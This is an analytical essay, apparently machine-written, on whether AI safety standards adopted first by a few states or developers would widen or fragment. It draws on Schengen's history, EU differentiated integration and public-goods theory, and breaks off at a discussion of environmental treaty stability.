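# Plurilateral AI safety standards: when some states or developers adopt common rules first

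## What it means for some to adopt a standard first

A plurilateral standard is a common rule that only some of the states or firms it concerns have adopted, though the rest may join later. The first adopters form the core group, and the affected states or firms that have not adopted the rule are outsiders. An outsider becomes a member by accession, a formal act that usually comes with conditions. Passport-free travel in Europe began this way, with five states. Since 2023 governments and companies have tried the same approach for artificial intelligence, mostly for frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and the developers that train them.

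A core group may draw in outsiders without weakening its rules (widening). The outsiders may instead adopt incompatible rules or form their own group (fragmentation). Or the effort may stall, with outsiders neither joining nor building an alternative.

The question became pressing for AI in September 2026. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press account of that month's speeches at the UN General Assembly, reported that President Donald Trump called international control of AI a "globalist scheme" and rejected it outright. The same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for "a single set of global principles and standards". Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* reported that he also told the Assembly Britain would try to persuade other countries to adopt rules on transparency and access to models, and technology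 companies to sign on. More than twenty leaders, most of them European, had just called for binding measures without American or Chinese support.

A rule that needs every state's consent cannot be adopted while the United States refuses it, so anyone who wants a common rule soon has to begin with fewer states. But the United States is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes as America's two leading AI labs. A core group without the United States therefore leaves out much of the AI development the rule is meant to govern.

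### Unilateral rules, clubs and open treaties

A unilateral rule is one government's law for its own territory. Chinese regulators wrote rules for generative AI in 2023, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a 2024 think-tank analysis. No other state had to agree to them. Foreign firms may follow such a rule to access the market, but foreign governments cannot join it.

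A treaty open to all from the start lies at the other end. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the usual definition of multilateralism from the political scientist John Ruggie: coordination among three or more states on generalised principles of conduct. Read literally, this definition also covers most plurilateral standards. An open treaty differs from them in whom its founders invite. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, had only twenty-three original members, but Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points out that its founders invited states widely and excluded none for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, joined a year later.

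Clubs are harder to tell apart from plurilateral standards, because both start small and can grow. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, began in December 2025 with the United States and five partners. The State Department said at the launch that it was not meant to isolate any one country. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the United States and nine partners were signing a declaration against the theft and smuggling of AI technology ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new name for AI). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposes closed and exclusive groupings in the field. Growth from six members to ten does not settle this disagreement, because a club grows when its members choose to let someone in, whereas a plurilateral standard grows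 when an outsider meets terms it could read beforehand. In practice the two are hard to separate, since existing members usually judge whether a candidate meets the terms.

### What an AI safety standard can require

The most familiar requirement is testing before release. A developer checks what a new model can do, and testers try to provoke it into harmful behaviour (red teaming). In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, later extended to fifteen, which included red teaming and reporting what their models can and cannot do.

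Outside evaluators do some of that testing. The US AI safety institute, a government testing body, had signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic by 2024 to collaborate on research and testing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked for independent evaluators to get complete access to the leading labs.

Incident reporting requires a member to tell others when something has gone wrong. The United States and China discussed an emergency channel of this type in September 2026, but VOA reported that it was still not working in mid-November.

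A capability threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their frameworks for measuring risk, to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to deploy models that exceed it. Brookings thought this could lead to a globally harmonised approach, though it found the Seoul commitments less specific than the White House ones. The commitments require each company to set a threshold but let it choose where, so a cautious company and a reckless one can both comply.

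A voluntary standard can demand more than a legally binding one. The Seoul promises are voluntary, but a promise to hold back a finished model could burden a company far more than a legal duty to file an annual report. Governments, too, often choose forms that create no legal duty. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement" and opens with shared interests and collective responsibility. Signatories to a statement of this type ordinarily risk little more than their reputations if they break it.

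### The case for starting small

The argument for beginning with a few is that agreement among everyone produces weak rules, while a willing few can agree on strong ones and admit others later without weakening those rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) modeled this formally in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. In the strategy they called "sequential construction", the founders admit candidates one after another, according to what each wants from the agreement.

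Gilligan, who disagrees with them, illustrates the model's first two premises with the example of eleven states that share a body of water. State 1 wants the least pollution, state 11 would tolerate the most, and the others fall in order between them. The members vote on a single limit that applies to every member. If all eleven join at once and a simple majority decides, they adopt the limit that the middle state, state 6, wants. If the decision needed consensus, state 11 could hold out for an even weaker limit. If only states 1 to 5 form an agreement, the middle state is state 3, and the limit is much stricter.

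The third is the hard one, and it fails under simple majority voting. Once the founders have admitted states 6 and 7, four of the seven members want a looser limit than state 3's and have the votes to adopt one. Downs and colleagues assume a two-thirds majority instead, and the same eleven states can show the difference. Suppose members start with no limit and tighten it in small steps as long as two-thirds of them agree.

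- With all eleven present, a step needs eight votes. Tightening stops at state 8's preferred limit, because only seven states want to go further.
- With states 1 to 5 alone, a step needs four votes, and tightening stops at state 4's limit.
- The five then admit the other six, one at a time. All six newcomers want a looser limit, and so does state 5. That makes seven votes out of eleven, one short of the eight they need, so the limit stays where the founders put it.

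The states and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so the order of entry alone moves the outcome from state 8's limit to state 4's. Political scientists call a result that depends on procedure as well as on what the members want a structure-induced equilibrium. Downs and colleagues claim that this effect of entry order greatly softens the trade-off between how many states an agreement includes and how much it demands of them. They checked this claim against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. That is a small sample, and in such cases it is hard to separate the effect of the order of entry from the early members' initial enthusiasm.

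The voting arithmetic also does not explain why state 11 would sign up to a limit far stricter than it prefers. It must gain something by joining or lose something by staying out. Otherwise it can free ride by continuing to pollute while enjoying the cleaner water that results from the other states' limits.

The main objection to starting small is that late joiners had no say in the rules. In the example, seven of the eleven members would loosen the limit but cannot, because the device that protects the founders' rule also stops newcomers from changing it. This complaint already arises in AI governance. Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on the subject. China signed the outcome of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and attended the second, in Seoul, but did not sign the Seoul Declaration.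 Brookings called the reason unclear and suggested that Beijing may be reluctant to join arrangements it sees as centred on the West. At the UN in September 2026, the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

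Defenders of starting small can reply that accession is voluntary, so a state that dislikes the terms can stay out. This is a fair answer for a state with no developers of its own and little at stake, but a much weaker one for a state like China, which has the developers and regulators to write different rules. The states whose exclusion from the drafting matters most are therefore the ones whose participation a core group on frontier AI most needs.

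Gilligan objects to the model itself, showing that its trade-off between breadth and strength follows from the assumption that every member must set its policy at the same level. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set a different level of greenhouse gas emissions for each member. In Gilligan's alternative model, one state proposes a list of members with a separate level for each, and the proposal takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Adding a reluctant state then doesn't loosen the limits on the others, so excluding it only loses whatever reduction it would have made. He grants that the single-level assumption fits some cases, such as a common currency.

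How the members write the standard determines which of the two models fits AI. A standard that names one level of capability at which every developer must stop and add safeguards resembles the single pollution limit, and the case for starting small applies. The Seoul commitments are closer to Gilligan's model, which may help explain why companies as different as the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42, a technology conglomerate from the United Arab Emirates, could both sign. But Gilligan's states bargain over one another's levels, while the Seoul companies each set their own. That made it easier to attract a broad group, so the range of signatories is little evidence that the commitments are strong.

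Admitting newcomers may also make a standard harder to tighten. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, examines whether a regime becomes less able to promote cooperation as it takes in members, given that these bodies work by consensus. The eleven states show how this could happen even under a two-thirds rule. The rule that prevents loosening also prevents tightening, since only three of the eleven want a stricter limit than state 4's. A frozen pollution limit may stay effective for decades, but a frozen test for frontier models probably would not, because the models change every few months and a rule can lose its effect without anyone voting to weaken it.

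### Four measures of widening and fragmentation

Core groups as different as a customs treaty and a company pledge can be compared on four measures: how many states or firms joined, what share of the relevant activity they account for, whether the rules weakened, and whether rival rules arose.

The number of adopters often doesn't show how much of the regulated activity they account for. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with only twenty-nine states and the European Community. Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals at issue.

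Most states can adopt a standard that still covers little frontier development. Suppose the world has forty-two states and ten developers of frontier models. Forty states adopt a rule requiring outside evaluators to test every frontier model trained on their territory before its release. State A, with six of the developers, and state B, with three, stay out. The standard has been adopted by 95 percent of states but covers only one developer. If that developer is small, it may account for perhaps 3 percent of the computing power used in frontier training. A pact between A and B alone would then include 5 percent of states and 97 percent of the computing power.

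Now suppose A offers to join if developers may test their own models, and the forty agree. Membership rises to forty-one and coverage to seven developers in ten, but this is not widening, because the rule no longer requires outside evaluators. Suppose B then forbids its developers to show unreleased models to anyone outside the company. B could keep this ban and still join under the diluted rule, because its developers could test their own models. B could not have adopted the original rule without repealing the ban, so under that rule the ban would have meant fragmentation. The mere existence of several codes is therefore weak evidence of rivalry. A company could, for example, follow the White House commitments and the Seoul ones at the same time.

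The share covered also depends on which activity the rule regulates. Suppose the forty states had applied their original rule to every frontier model sold on their territory, wherever its developer trained it, and that 60 percent of the world's customers live there. The rule would then cover 60 percent of customers without any new signatories, though A and B could still train and use untested models at home.

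## Schengen: from five states to twenty-nine

These four measures need a group with a long record, and Europe's record of passport-free travel goes back more than forty years. On 14 June 1985, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed an agreement near the Luxembourg village of Schengen to phase out checks at their common borders. All five were among the ten members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), but their agreement was an ordinary treaty outside Community law.

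The Community's ten members could not agree on whether it had the power to abolish border controls, and the five that were ready to abolish them did not want to wait. Community law at the time had no procedure for a few members to go ahead within it. Three of the five, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, had already opened the borders between themselves, which gave the group something to build on.

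The 1985 agreement was modest. Officers would watch cars pass at reduced speed instead of stopping each one, people living near a border could cross it away from the fixed checkpoints, and the governments would bring their visa policies closer together. It took a second treaty, the Schengen Convention of 1990, to end the checks altogether.

### How the 1990 convention worked

The convention's central rule let people cross a border between two members at any point without a check. Most of its other provisions deal with problems this rule creates.

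If Germany stops checking travellers from France, anyone French officers admit at a Paris airport can go on to Germany. German security then depends on how carefully the French officers work. The convention therefore set common rules for the external border, the one between any member and the outside world, with the same conditions of entry everywhere.

Visas raise the same difficulty, since a traveller turned down by Germany could apply to the Netherlands and then drive into Germany. The members therefore agreed on a common short-stay visa that any of them can issue and all of them accept. Today it allows a stay of up to 90 days in any 180-day period.

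Open borders also help fleeing suspects, because police officers normally lose their powers at the frontier. The convention let officers continue surveillance or a pursuit in a neighbouring member state under set conditions. It also committed the members' police forces and courts to help one another.

These parts work together through a shared database, the Schengen Information System. Police in one state enter an alert about a wanted person, a stolen car or a foreigner who should be refused entry, and border guards in another state see it when they check that person or car. Without the database, an officer in Lisbon could apply the common entry rules correctly and still admit someone whom Germany had banned.

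The convention also allowed a member to bring back checks at its own borders for a limited time if public policy or national security required it.

### Who joined, and on what terms

Border checks ended on 26 March 1995, almost ten years after the first five states signed. Spain and Portugal had signed in the meantime, so seven states opened their borders together. Twenty-two more have joined since.

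| Checks lifted from | States | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain | 7 |
| October and December 1997 | Italy, Austria | 9 |
| January 2000 | Greece | 10 |
| March 2001 | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden | 15 |
| December 2007 | Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | 24 |
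| December 2008 | Switzerland | 25 |
| December 2011 | Liechtenstein | 26 |
| January 2023 | Croatia | 27 |
| March 2024 | Bulgaria, Romania (land borders from January 2025) | 29 |

Opening borders took longer than signing up to Schengen. Italy signed in November 1990 and waited almost seven years for border checks to end. Greece signed in 1992 and waited slightly longer.

By 1997 every EU member except the United Kingdom and Ireland had signed. The Amsterdam Treaty, negotiated that year and in effect from 1999, moved the Schengen rules into EU law. The EU could then change them through its ordinary law-making, without asking each original signatory to ratify the change. Any state that joined the EU afterwards had to accept all the Schengen rules (the Schengen *acquis*) in its accession treaty.

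The United Kingdom and Ireland negotiated opt-outs. The British government would not give up its border checks. Irish governments were more favourable to Schengen, but Ireland and the United Kingdom have shared a passport-free zone, the Common Travel Area, since 1923. Joining Schengen without the British would have meant controls on the land border with Northern Ireland. Ireland kept its border checks but asked to take part in the Schengen Information System, through which members share police data.

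An older passport-free zone drew Norway and Iceland into Schengen. The Nordic countries had allowed free movement among themselves since the 1950s. When Denmark, Finland and Sweden decided to join Schengen, Norway and Iceland faced an external border with them if they stayed out. Neither belonged to the EU, and the convention was open only to EU members, so they joined through separate association agreements. Norway's main partners were joining Schengen, while Ireland's only partner, the UK, was staying out. This probably explains the different outcomes better than any difference in how much Norway and Ireland valued open borders.

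Switzerland and Liechtenstein later used the same route. All four non-EU members attend the committees that discuss new Schengen rules, but they have no vote. If one of them dislikes a new rule, it can realistically only accept the rule or leave. Late joiners to any standard can complain that they had no say in the rules, and these four accepted that position permanently. Swiss voters approved this arrangement in a 2005 referendum. So a lack of influence does not by itself keep outsiders away if membership is worth enough to them.

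The states that joined after the original five had very different amounts of choice. Eight were EU members that signed before the Amsterdam Treaty and could have stayed out. Four were outside the EU. The other twelve, half of the growth from five to twenty-nine, entered the EU in 2004 or later and had to accept the Schengen rules as a condition of membership.

### The entry test and the veto

A candidate that has accepted the Schengen rules must also show that it can apply them before border controls are lifted. Cyprus, the only EU state that still has to join, shows what that involves.

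Cyprus entered the EU in 2004 and declared itself ready for evaluation in May 2019, according to UNN's *Schengen set to expand* (2026). The evaluations took place between 2019 and 2023 and produced 120 recommendations, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν άναψε το «πράσινο φως» για την πλήρη ένταξη της Κύπρου* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Cyprus Is Ready To Fully Integrate Into The Schengen Area* reports that Cyprus made changes in areas including border surveillance, staffing, training, visa law, data protection and the exchange of information between police forces. Cyprus connected to the Schengen Information System in July 2023, years before any lifting of checks, so the other members could first watch how it used the database.

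On 1 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, concluded that Cyprus met the conditions, seven and a half years after Cyprus had asked for its evaluation. The decision now passes to the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member governments. After the European Parliament gives an opinion, the 25 EU states already in Schengen must all agree. If they do, Cyprus will undergo another evaluation within a year of full entry.

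The technical stage has published rules and a list of tasks, but the political stage has neither, and a single government can block entry for any reason. Romania and Bulgaria, which joined the EU in 2007, waited more than thirteen years for full entry after the Commission declared them technically ready in 2011. Governments including Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Austria held them up, citing corruption, organised crime and illegal immigration. Croatia joined the EU six years after Romania and Bulgaria but entered Schengen before them. The Council lifted air and sea checks for the two countries in March 2024 and land checks on 1 January 2025.

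A government that uses its veto has a serious argument. Once internal checks are gone, every member relies on the newcomer's external border, and a technical evaluation can show that a country has trained its guards and installed its databases, but not that the guards refuse bribes. However, the candidate bears almost all the harm from a veto. Dutch and Austrian citizens could travel freely through most of Europe while Romanian lorries queued, so the objecting governments had little reason to hurry. The long wait also weakened the incentive to meet the test, since Romania and Bulgaria had met it and gained nothing for over a decade. Both kept trying to join, but EU law obliged them to, and there was no other passport-free area they could join instead.

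Cyprus could face the same obstacle. The Green Line, a ceasefire line, has divided the island since Turkish troops occupied the north in 1974, and the EU does not recognise it as an external border. UNN's *Cyprus to be recognized as ready to become the new Schengen member* (2026), relaying a Politico report, reported that Austria and the Netherlands had voiced concerns about migrants crossing from the north and travelling on to the mainland. The Commission has proposed special rules for the line. According to Newsit, these rules leave the existing regulation unchanged and set down checks that the Commission already regards as equal to Schengen standards, with stricter arrangements at the crossings beside a British military base. Sceptical ministers may therefore doubt that the rules add much.

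A Cypriot official told Cyprus Mail (*EU backs Cyprus Schengen accession in new report*, 2026) that Cyprus would address other states' worries about the Green Line only after it was formally found technically ready, to avoid earlier political objections. That sequence may have kept political objections out of the evaluation, but it leaves the hardest question until last. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus’ Schengen accession again not on agenda of next EU Council meeting* (2026) reported that Cyprus was not on the provisional agenda for the ministers' meeting of 3 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *European Commission declares Cyprus ready to join the Schengen Area* gave 1 July 2027 as a possible entry date.

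### Border checks since 2015

While the group was still taking in members, some of the existing ones were bringing back the checks that the convention had abolished. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law that now contains the border rules, permits this for a serious threat to public policy or internal security. The European Commission describes it as a last resort and sets out the time limits:

- For a threat that nobody foresaw, a state may start checks immediately for one month and extend them to three months at most.
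- For a foreseeable threat, it may impose checks for up to six months at a time, and for no more than two years in all.
- In a "major exceptional situation" it may add two further periods of six months, which brings the maximum to three years.

These limits date from a 2024 reform. The code previously allowed six months in total for an ordinary foreseeable threat, and the EU raised that limit after several governments had exceeded it for years.

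Each state must notify the Commission of its checks, and the Commission keeps a list, *Member States' notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026), which had 500 entries by 10 August 2026. The first 36 run from October 2006 to June 2015, and most of them concern a summit, a football championship or some other event that lasted a few days. Iceland twice checked flights because members of the Hells Angels motorcycle club were coming. The other 464 entries begin in September 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving in Europe.

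That contrast overstates the change somewhat, because every renewal gets a new number and more than fifty entries from the spring of 2020 deal with COVID-19. But the later checks also differ in scope. In November 2019, Germany notified checks only on its border with Austria. Its notification for March to September 2026 covers all nine of its land borders.

Ten states had border checks in force on 10 August 2026: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Germany was checking its borders with Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Poland, and all four were checking theirs with Germany. On 1 August Italy began checking flights and ferries from Spain, after large numbers of migrants had entered Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast. A week later Spain began checking those from Italy. Spain's notification cites migration within the Schengen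 area, though the timing looks a lot like retaliation.

By early November the number had fallen to eight. UA.News' *Border checks will continue in 2027 in the seven Schengen countries* (2026) reported that Italy and Spain had dropped their checks on each other and that the Netherlands had stopped in late September. Seven of the eight had told the Commission they would continue into 2027.

Some of these "temporary" checks are now more than a decade old. UA.News dates Germany's to 13 September 2015, Austria's to 16 September, Sweden's to that November and Denmark's to January 2016. It gives November 2018 for France, but the Commission's list shows French notifications going back to 13 November 2015, with a one-day gap in October 2018. Checks can last eleven years despite a three-year maximum because governments keep announcing new periods, often citing new threats. Germany's recent notifications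 list irregular migration, people smuggling, the strain on asylum reception, Russia's war against Ukraine and the situation in the Middle East, so at least one reason will nearly always be current.

The Commission monitors the checks and must in some cases give an opinion on them, but the member state decides. In June 2026 the Commission tried to persuade governments to end them. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, said in a European Commission (2026) press release that new systems at the external border had put governments "in the position to work towards phasing out controls at internal borders". There was some evidence for this, since Cyprus Mail reported that illegal crossings into the EU had fallen by 26 percent in 2025 and that a new electronic register of entries and exits was running. Euronews' *Germany rejects EU request to scrap internal border controls* (2026) reported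 that Germany refused within two days. Denmark, Norway and Sweden later gave notice of another six months of checks, to May 2027.

Private citizens have had more success, at least in court. Deutschlandfunk's *Gericht in Dresden* (2026) reported in November that a court in Dresden had found German border checks unlawful. One plaintiff was from Görlitz, a town that the German-Polish border runs through, and crossed almost every day because his family lives on both sides. Courts in Koblenz and Munich had already reached similar conclusions. The checks continued anyway, and the German interior minister extended them to mid-March 2027.

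These controls are lighter than the border checks of 1984. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Сім країн Шенгенської зони продовжать проводити перевірки на кордонах у 2027 році* (2026) describes them as mostly spot checks and adds that most people travelling by car or train still cross without stopping. Norway checks only ferry ports, and Italy only its border with Slovenia. About 1.7 million people cross an internal border to get to work, and full passport control would disrupt their commutes far more than the current checks do.

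### Schengen on the four measures

Schengen has grown from five states to twenty-nine, including 25 of the EU's 27 members, and no state has left.

Schengen also covers a large share of the relevant activity, and it did so earlier than one would expect with only five founders. The territories of the five original signatories, counting all of today's Germany, hold about 39 percent of the area's present population of 453 million. They also lie next to one another in the middle of western Europe, where open borders are most useful. The United Kingdom is the largest European economy to have refused to join.

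Schengen's rules have weakened in some areas but not in others. The demands on newcomers have stayed high, and the external border now has more technology and more evaluation than in 1995. But the convention's central promise, that people can cross internal borders without a check, has become less reliable. In November 2026, eight of the twenty-nine states had reintroduced checks, and about 60 percent of the area's population lives in those eight.

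Seven of the eight are early members, which does not fit well with the theory that a group weakens because it admits less committed members. France and Germany are founders, and Austria, Italy, Denmark, Norway and Sweden had all opened their borders by 2001. Only Poland joined in a later round. In the eleven-state example, by contrast, the newcomers wanted a looser limit. The early members' complaint is partly about the newcomers, though. Austria checks its borders with Hungary, Slovenia, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and Sweden mentioned shortcomings at the external borders in a notification from before the pandemic. On 1 January 2025, the day that land checks with Romania and Bulgaria ended, Bulgaria began six months of checks on the Romanian border, citing illegal migration. Widening may therefore have weakened the rule indirectly, by making the older members trust the external border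 less. But it is hard to explain in that way why Germany also checks travellers from France and the Netherlands.

Schengen's record is nearly perfect on the last measure, rival rules. No competing European border area arose in response to it. The Common Travel Area between Ireland and the United Kingdom is six decades older and has not expanded to include Schengen states, and the Nordic zone is now wholly inside Schengen. Schengen therefore grew without splitting into rival areas, and most of its weakening came from within.

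### What a group of AI regulators would lack

Several things that helped Schengen to grow would be missing from a group of governments that agreed on safety rules for AI.

Schengen can limit its main benefit to members, since a state outside it cannot give its citizens passport-free travel to Paris. AI safety rules are different. If a few governments make a developer test its model more thoroughly, people elsewhere who use the same model get the safer product too. The closest equivalent to a members-only benefit that AI regulators could copy is probably Schengen's information system. Governments could share test results and incident reports only with states that contribute their own, which needs no physical border. The Irish case suggests a limit, however, because an outsider may ask for the data and still decline the main obligation.

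An AI group would also lack a larger benefit to attach its rules to. Twelve of the twenty-four states that followed the founders accepted Schengen because they wanted EU membership, with its market, subsidies and political protection. A state considering an AI safety standard would have to find the standard itself worthwhile, unless the core group tied it to something else that outsiders want.

Thirteen EU members had signed the Schengen treaties before the Amsterdam Treaty put the rules into EU law, so the early growth did not depend on the Commission or the EU courts enforcing them. But all thirteen already shared the EU's legal order, had long experience of keeping agreements with one another, and expected to keep dealing with one another for decades. The United States and China do not have that kind of relationship, and a core group on frontier AI would sooner or later need at least one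 of them.

Schengen's pace would also be a problem for AI standards. Schengen took almost ten years to get from signature to open borders, and Cyprus has spent more than seven years on its evaluation. That pace works for borders because they change slowly, but a seven-year evaluation of a state's AI testing regime would cover models that were no longer in use by the time it ended.

The veto would also make less sense for AI. The governments that kept Romania out believed that doing so protected the other members, because travellers from Romania still had to pass a check. But a state with its own frontier developers can endanger the members even if they exclude it, because its models can cause harm abroad. Excluding it would give the members little protection and reduce their influence over its developers. A core group would have a better reason to restrict access to its confidential material,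 such as details of dangerous capabilities or of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and it could control that access separately from membership.

The reintroduced border checks show the risk of allowing exceptions to common rules. An AI agreement would almost certainly let members set the rules aside for national security, because governments rarely give up that right. Schengen has a similar clause, and some governments have relied on it for eleven years despite written time limits, a monitoring body and courts that hear complaints from individuals. Without those safeguards, an exception in an AI agreement would probably expand faster, particularly if each government could decide for itself when an emergency had ended.

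## Why outsiders join or stay out

*Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union* (Kölliker, 2001) argues that when willing EU members go ahead with a policy, whether the reluctant ones eventually join depends largely on the kind of benefit it produces. The core group attracts outsiders if it can keep the benefit to itself, but repels them if they gain by staying out. Schengen's members, for example, can withhold passport-free travel from everyone else, and four states outside the EU wanted it enough to accept rules they have no vote on.

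### Benefits that members can withhold

Kölliker's categories come from the economics of public goods, which sorts benefits by two properties. The first is excludability, the providers' ability to keep others from enjoying the benefit. A state can refuse someone a visa, but states that clean up a shared sea can't keep the cleaner water from a neighbour that did nothing. The second is how an additional user affects the benefit. It may shrink, like a fish stock when another fleet arrives, or stay the same, like a weather forecast. It may also grow through what economists call a network effect, as when each new subscriber makes a telephone network more useful.

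Together the two properties give six kinds of benefit, which Kölliker ranks by how strongly they attract outsiders. Excludable benefits with network effects rank highest, and they attract outsiders more strongly as the group grows. Each country that opened its borders under Schengen made the area more useful to its members, so the states still outside were missing more.

Common-pool resources are open to everyone and shrink with use. If ten states limit their fishing, an eleventh can catch the fish they leave. As more states accept the limit, an outsider gains more from staying out and becomes less likely to join.

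Schimmelfennig, in *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union*, restates the theory in terms of side effects on outsiders. If a few states adopt an ambitious climate policy, they pay for it while everyone benefits, so the rest have little reason to join. But a state outside an integrated market may lose foreign investment to the states inside it, which gives it a reason to join. He adds that the group must be large enough to deal with the problem, and warns that voluntary schemes for sharing risks tend to collapse because the states with the lowest risks leave.

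### The euro, taxes and a prosecutor's office

Kölliker tested the theory on four European policies. The single currency, Schengen and the Dublin Convention (a 1990 treaty on which state handles an asylum claim) had gone well, and he found that all three had strong features of excludable network benefits. Tax harmonisation had proved extremely difficult, and he classed it as a common-pool problem. The record since then is a better test, because he had only four cases and was writing only two years after the euro's launch.

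The euro area grew from eleven states in 1999 to twenty-one in January 2026, when Bulgaria joined, but this growth is weaker support for the theory than it appears. The United Kingdom, Denmark and Sweden, the three EU members outside the euro when Kölliker published, never joined. The nine states that joined after 2001 all entered the EU in 2004 or later, under accession treaties that committed them to adopt the euro once they qualified. The currency therefore spread through a condition of EU membership, much as Schengen did in its later rounds.

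The reasons for staying out also vary more than the theory suggests. *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union* (Schimmelfennig and Tekin, 2023) found that Denmark and Sweden would easily meet the economic criteria for the euro but lacked public support, while the governments of Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary lacked the political will. Bulgaria and Romania wanted the euro but struggled to qualify, and Bulgaria is the only state that has joined since then. Denmark takes part in the European exchange rate mechanism, which keeps its currency close to the euro. This gives it much of the euro's exchange-rate stability without joining, but it has no vote on euro interest rates.

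In taxation, by contrast, a state can benefit from staying out. If most other states agree to tax company profits more heavily, its lower rate can attract companies. However, the EU's voting rules offer a competing explanation for its slow progress towards common company taxes, because tax laws need every member's consent and a low-tax state can block them.

The EU's enhanced cooperation procedure helps to separate the two explanations. As a last resort, it lets at least nine members adopt a law that binds only themselves, and others can join later. In 2013 eleven states got permission to use it to create a common tax on financial transactions. Outsiders could no longer veto the law, but traders could still move their business to London, which was outside the group. Estonia later withdrew, and the remaining ten never agreed on a text. This supports Kölliker, although the participants still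 needed unanimity among themselves, so any one of them could veto the law.

The European Public Prosecutor's Office fits the theory less well. It prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, and since all EU members pay into that budget, those outside the office also benefit from its work. Kölliker's theory would therefore predict that outsiders have only a weak incentive to join. Yet the office began as an enhanced cooperation of twenty states in 2017 and had twenty-four by the end of 2024. Poland joined a few months after a new government took office in Warsaw, and the new government probably explains its entry better than any change in the benefits.

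### How often partial participation ended

Individual cases can't show how often outsiders later join. Frank Schimmelfennig and Thomas Winzen tried to measure this for the whole EU in their book *Ever Looser Union?* (2020). They used two datasets, which Winzen describes as covering the EU's treaties from 1952 to 2020 and its legislation from 1958 to 2018. Both record cases where the law exempts a member state from a rule that binds the others, whether the state asked for the exemption or the others insisted on it.

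*Mapping Differentiated Integration*, a 2020 book chapter, concludes that most exemptions from EU rules are temporary and last only a few years, though a small and stable group of outsiders formed around Denmark and the United Kingdom. The paper *Differentiated EU integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2020) describes the core as "inclusive and open".

*What is differentiated integration?*, a manual from the InDivEU research project, counts every possible pairing of an EU member state with a treaty article. Exemptions applied to 11.3 percent of these pairings at the peak in 2006, just before Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU, but the share had fallen to 4.6 percent by 2020.

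However, the average combines two very different groups of exemptions. Schimmelfennig and Tekin updated the treaty data to early 2023 and found that almost 90 percent of the exemptions agreed when new members joined had expired. Exemptions lasted much longer when they arose from members deepening their cooperation in core state powers, such as money and border control. More than 40 percent of these were still active.

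The 90 percent figure is weak evidence for Kölliker's argument. Many of these exemptions had an end date from the start, and some existed to protect the older members. After the 2004 enlargement, for example, the older members could keep their labour markets closed to workers from most of the new members for up to seven years. The new members wanted access from the first day but had to wait for the restrictions to end.

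For ordinary legislation, InDivEU reports that 19.6 percent of exemptions were temporary by design, 35.3 percent expired although this had not been planned, and 45.0 percent were permanent. According to InDivEU, the last figure is too high, because many recent exemptions will probably still expire. The unplanned expiries come closest to the theory that benefits lead outsiders to join, but an exemption can also end for other reasons. The United Kingdom, for example, held a seventh of all active treaty exemptions before it left the EU, and its departure ended all of them without adding a participant.

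Denmark's exemption from the common defence policy lasted almost thirty years. Danish voters ended it in a referendum in June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This was the first referendum to remove a Danish opt-out. In 2015, voters had chosen to keep the one on justice and home affairs. The invasion made membership in the defence policy more valuable without any action by the core group.

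The counts also give every exemption the same weight. In *Opting out from European Union legislation*, Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues (2017) found exemptions in 752 of the 4,456 laws that the EU adopted between 1958 and 2012. They acknowledge that staying out of monetary union may matter far more than an exemption about types of waste. They report that more than 90 percent of treaty exemptions concern the internal market, Schengen or monetary union, and that exemptions last when they are based on principled rejection. The lasting exemptions are therefore concentrated in money and borders, where Kölliker expects the strongest pull on outsiders to join.

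This is consistent with his argument, because a benefit can attract a state and still be worth less to it than its own currency or border guards. But the type of benefit isn't enough to predict who joins, because what states would give up by joining also matters and differs from state to state.

### How large a core group can get

Economists who study environmental treaties have tried to calculate how many states will join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. The treaty therefore lasts only if its membership is stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

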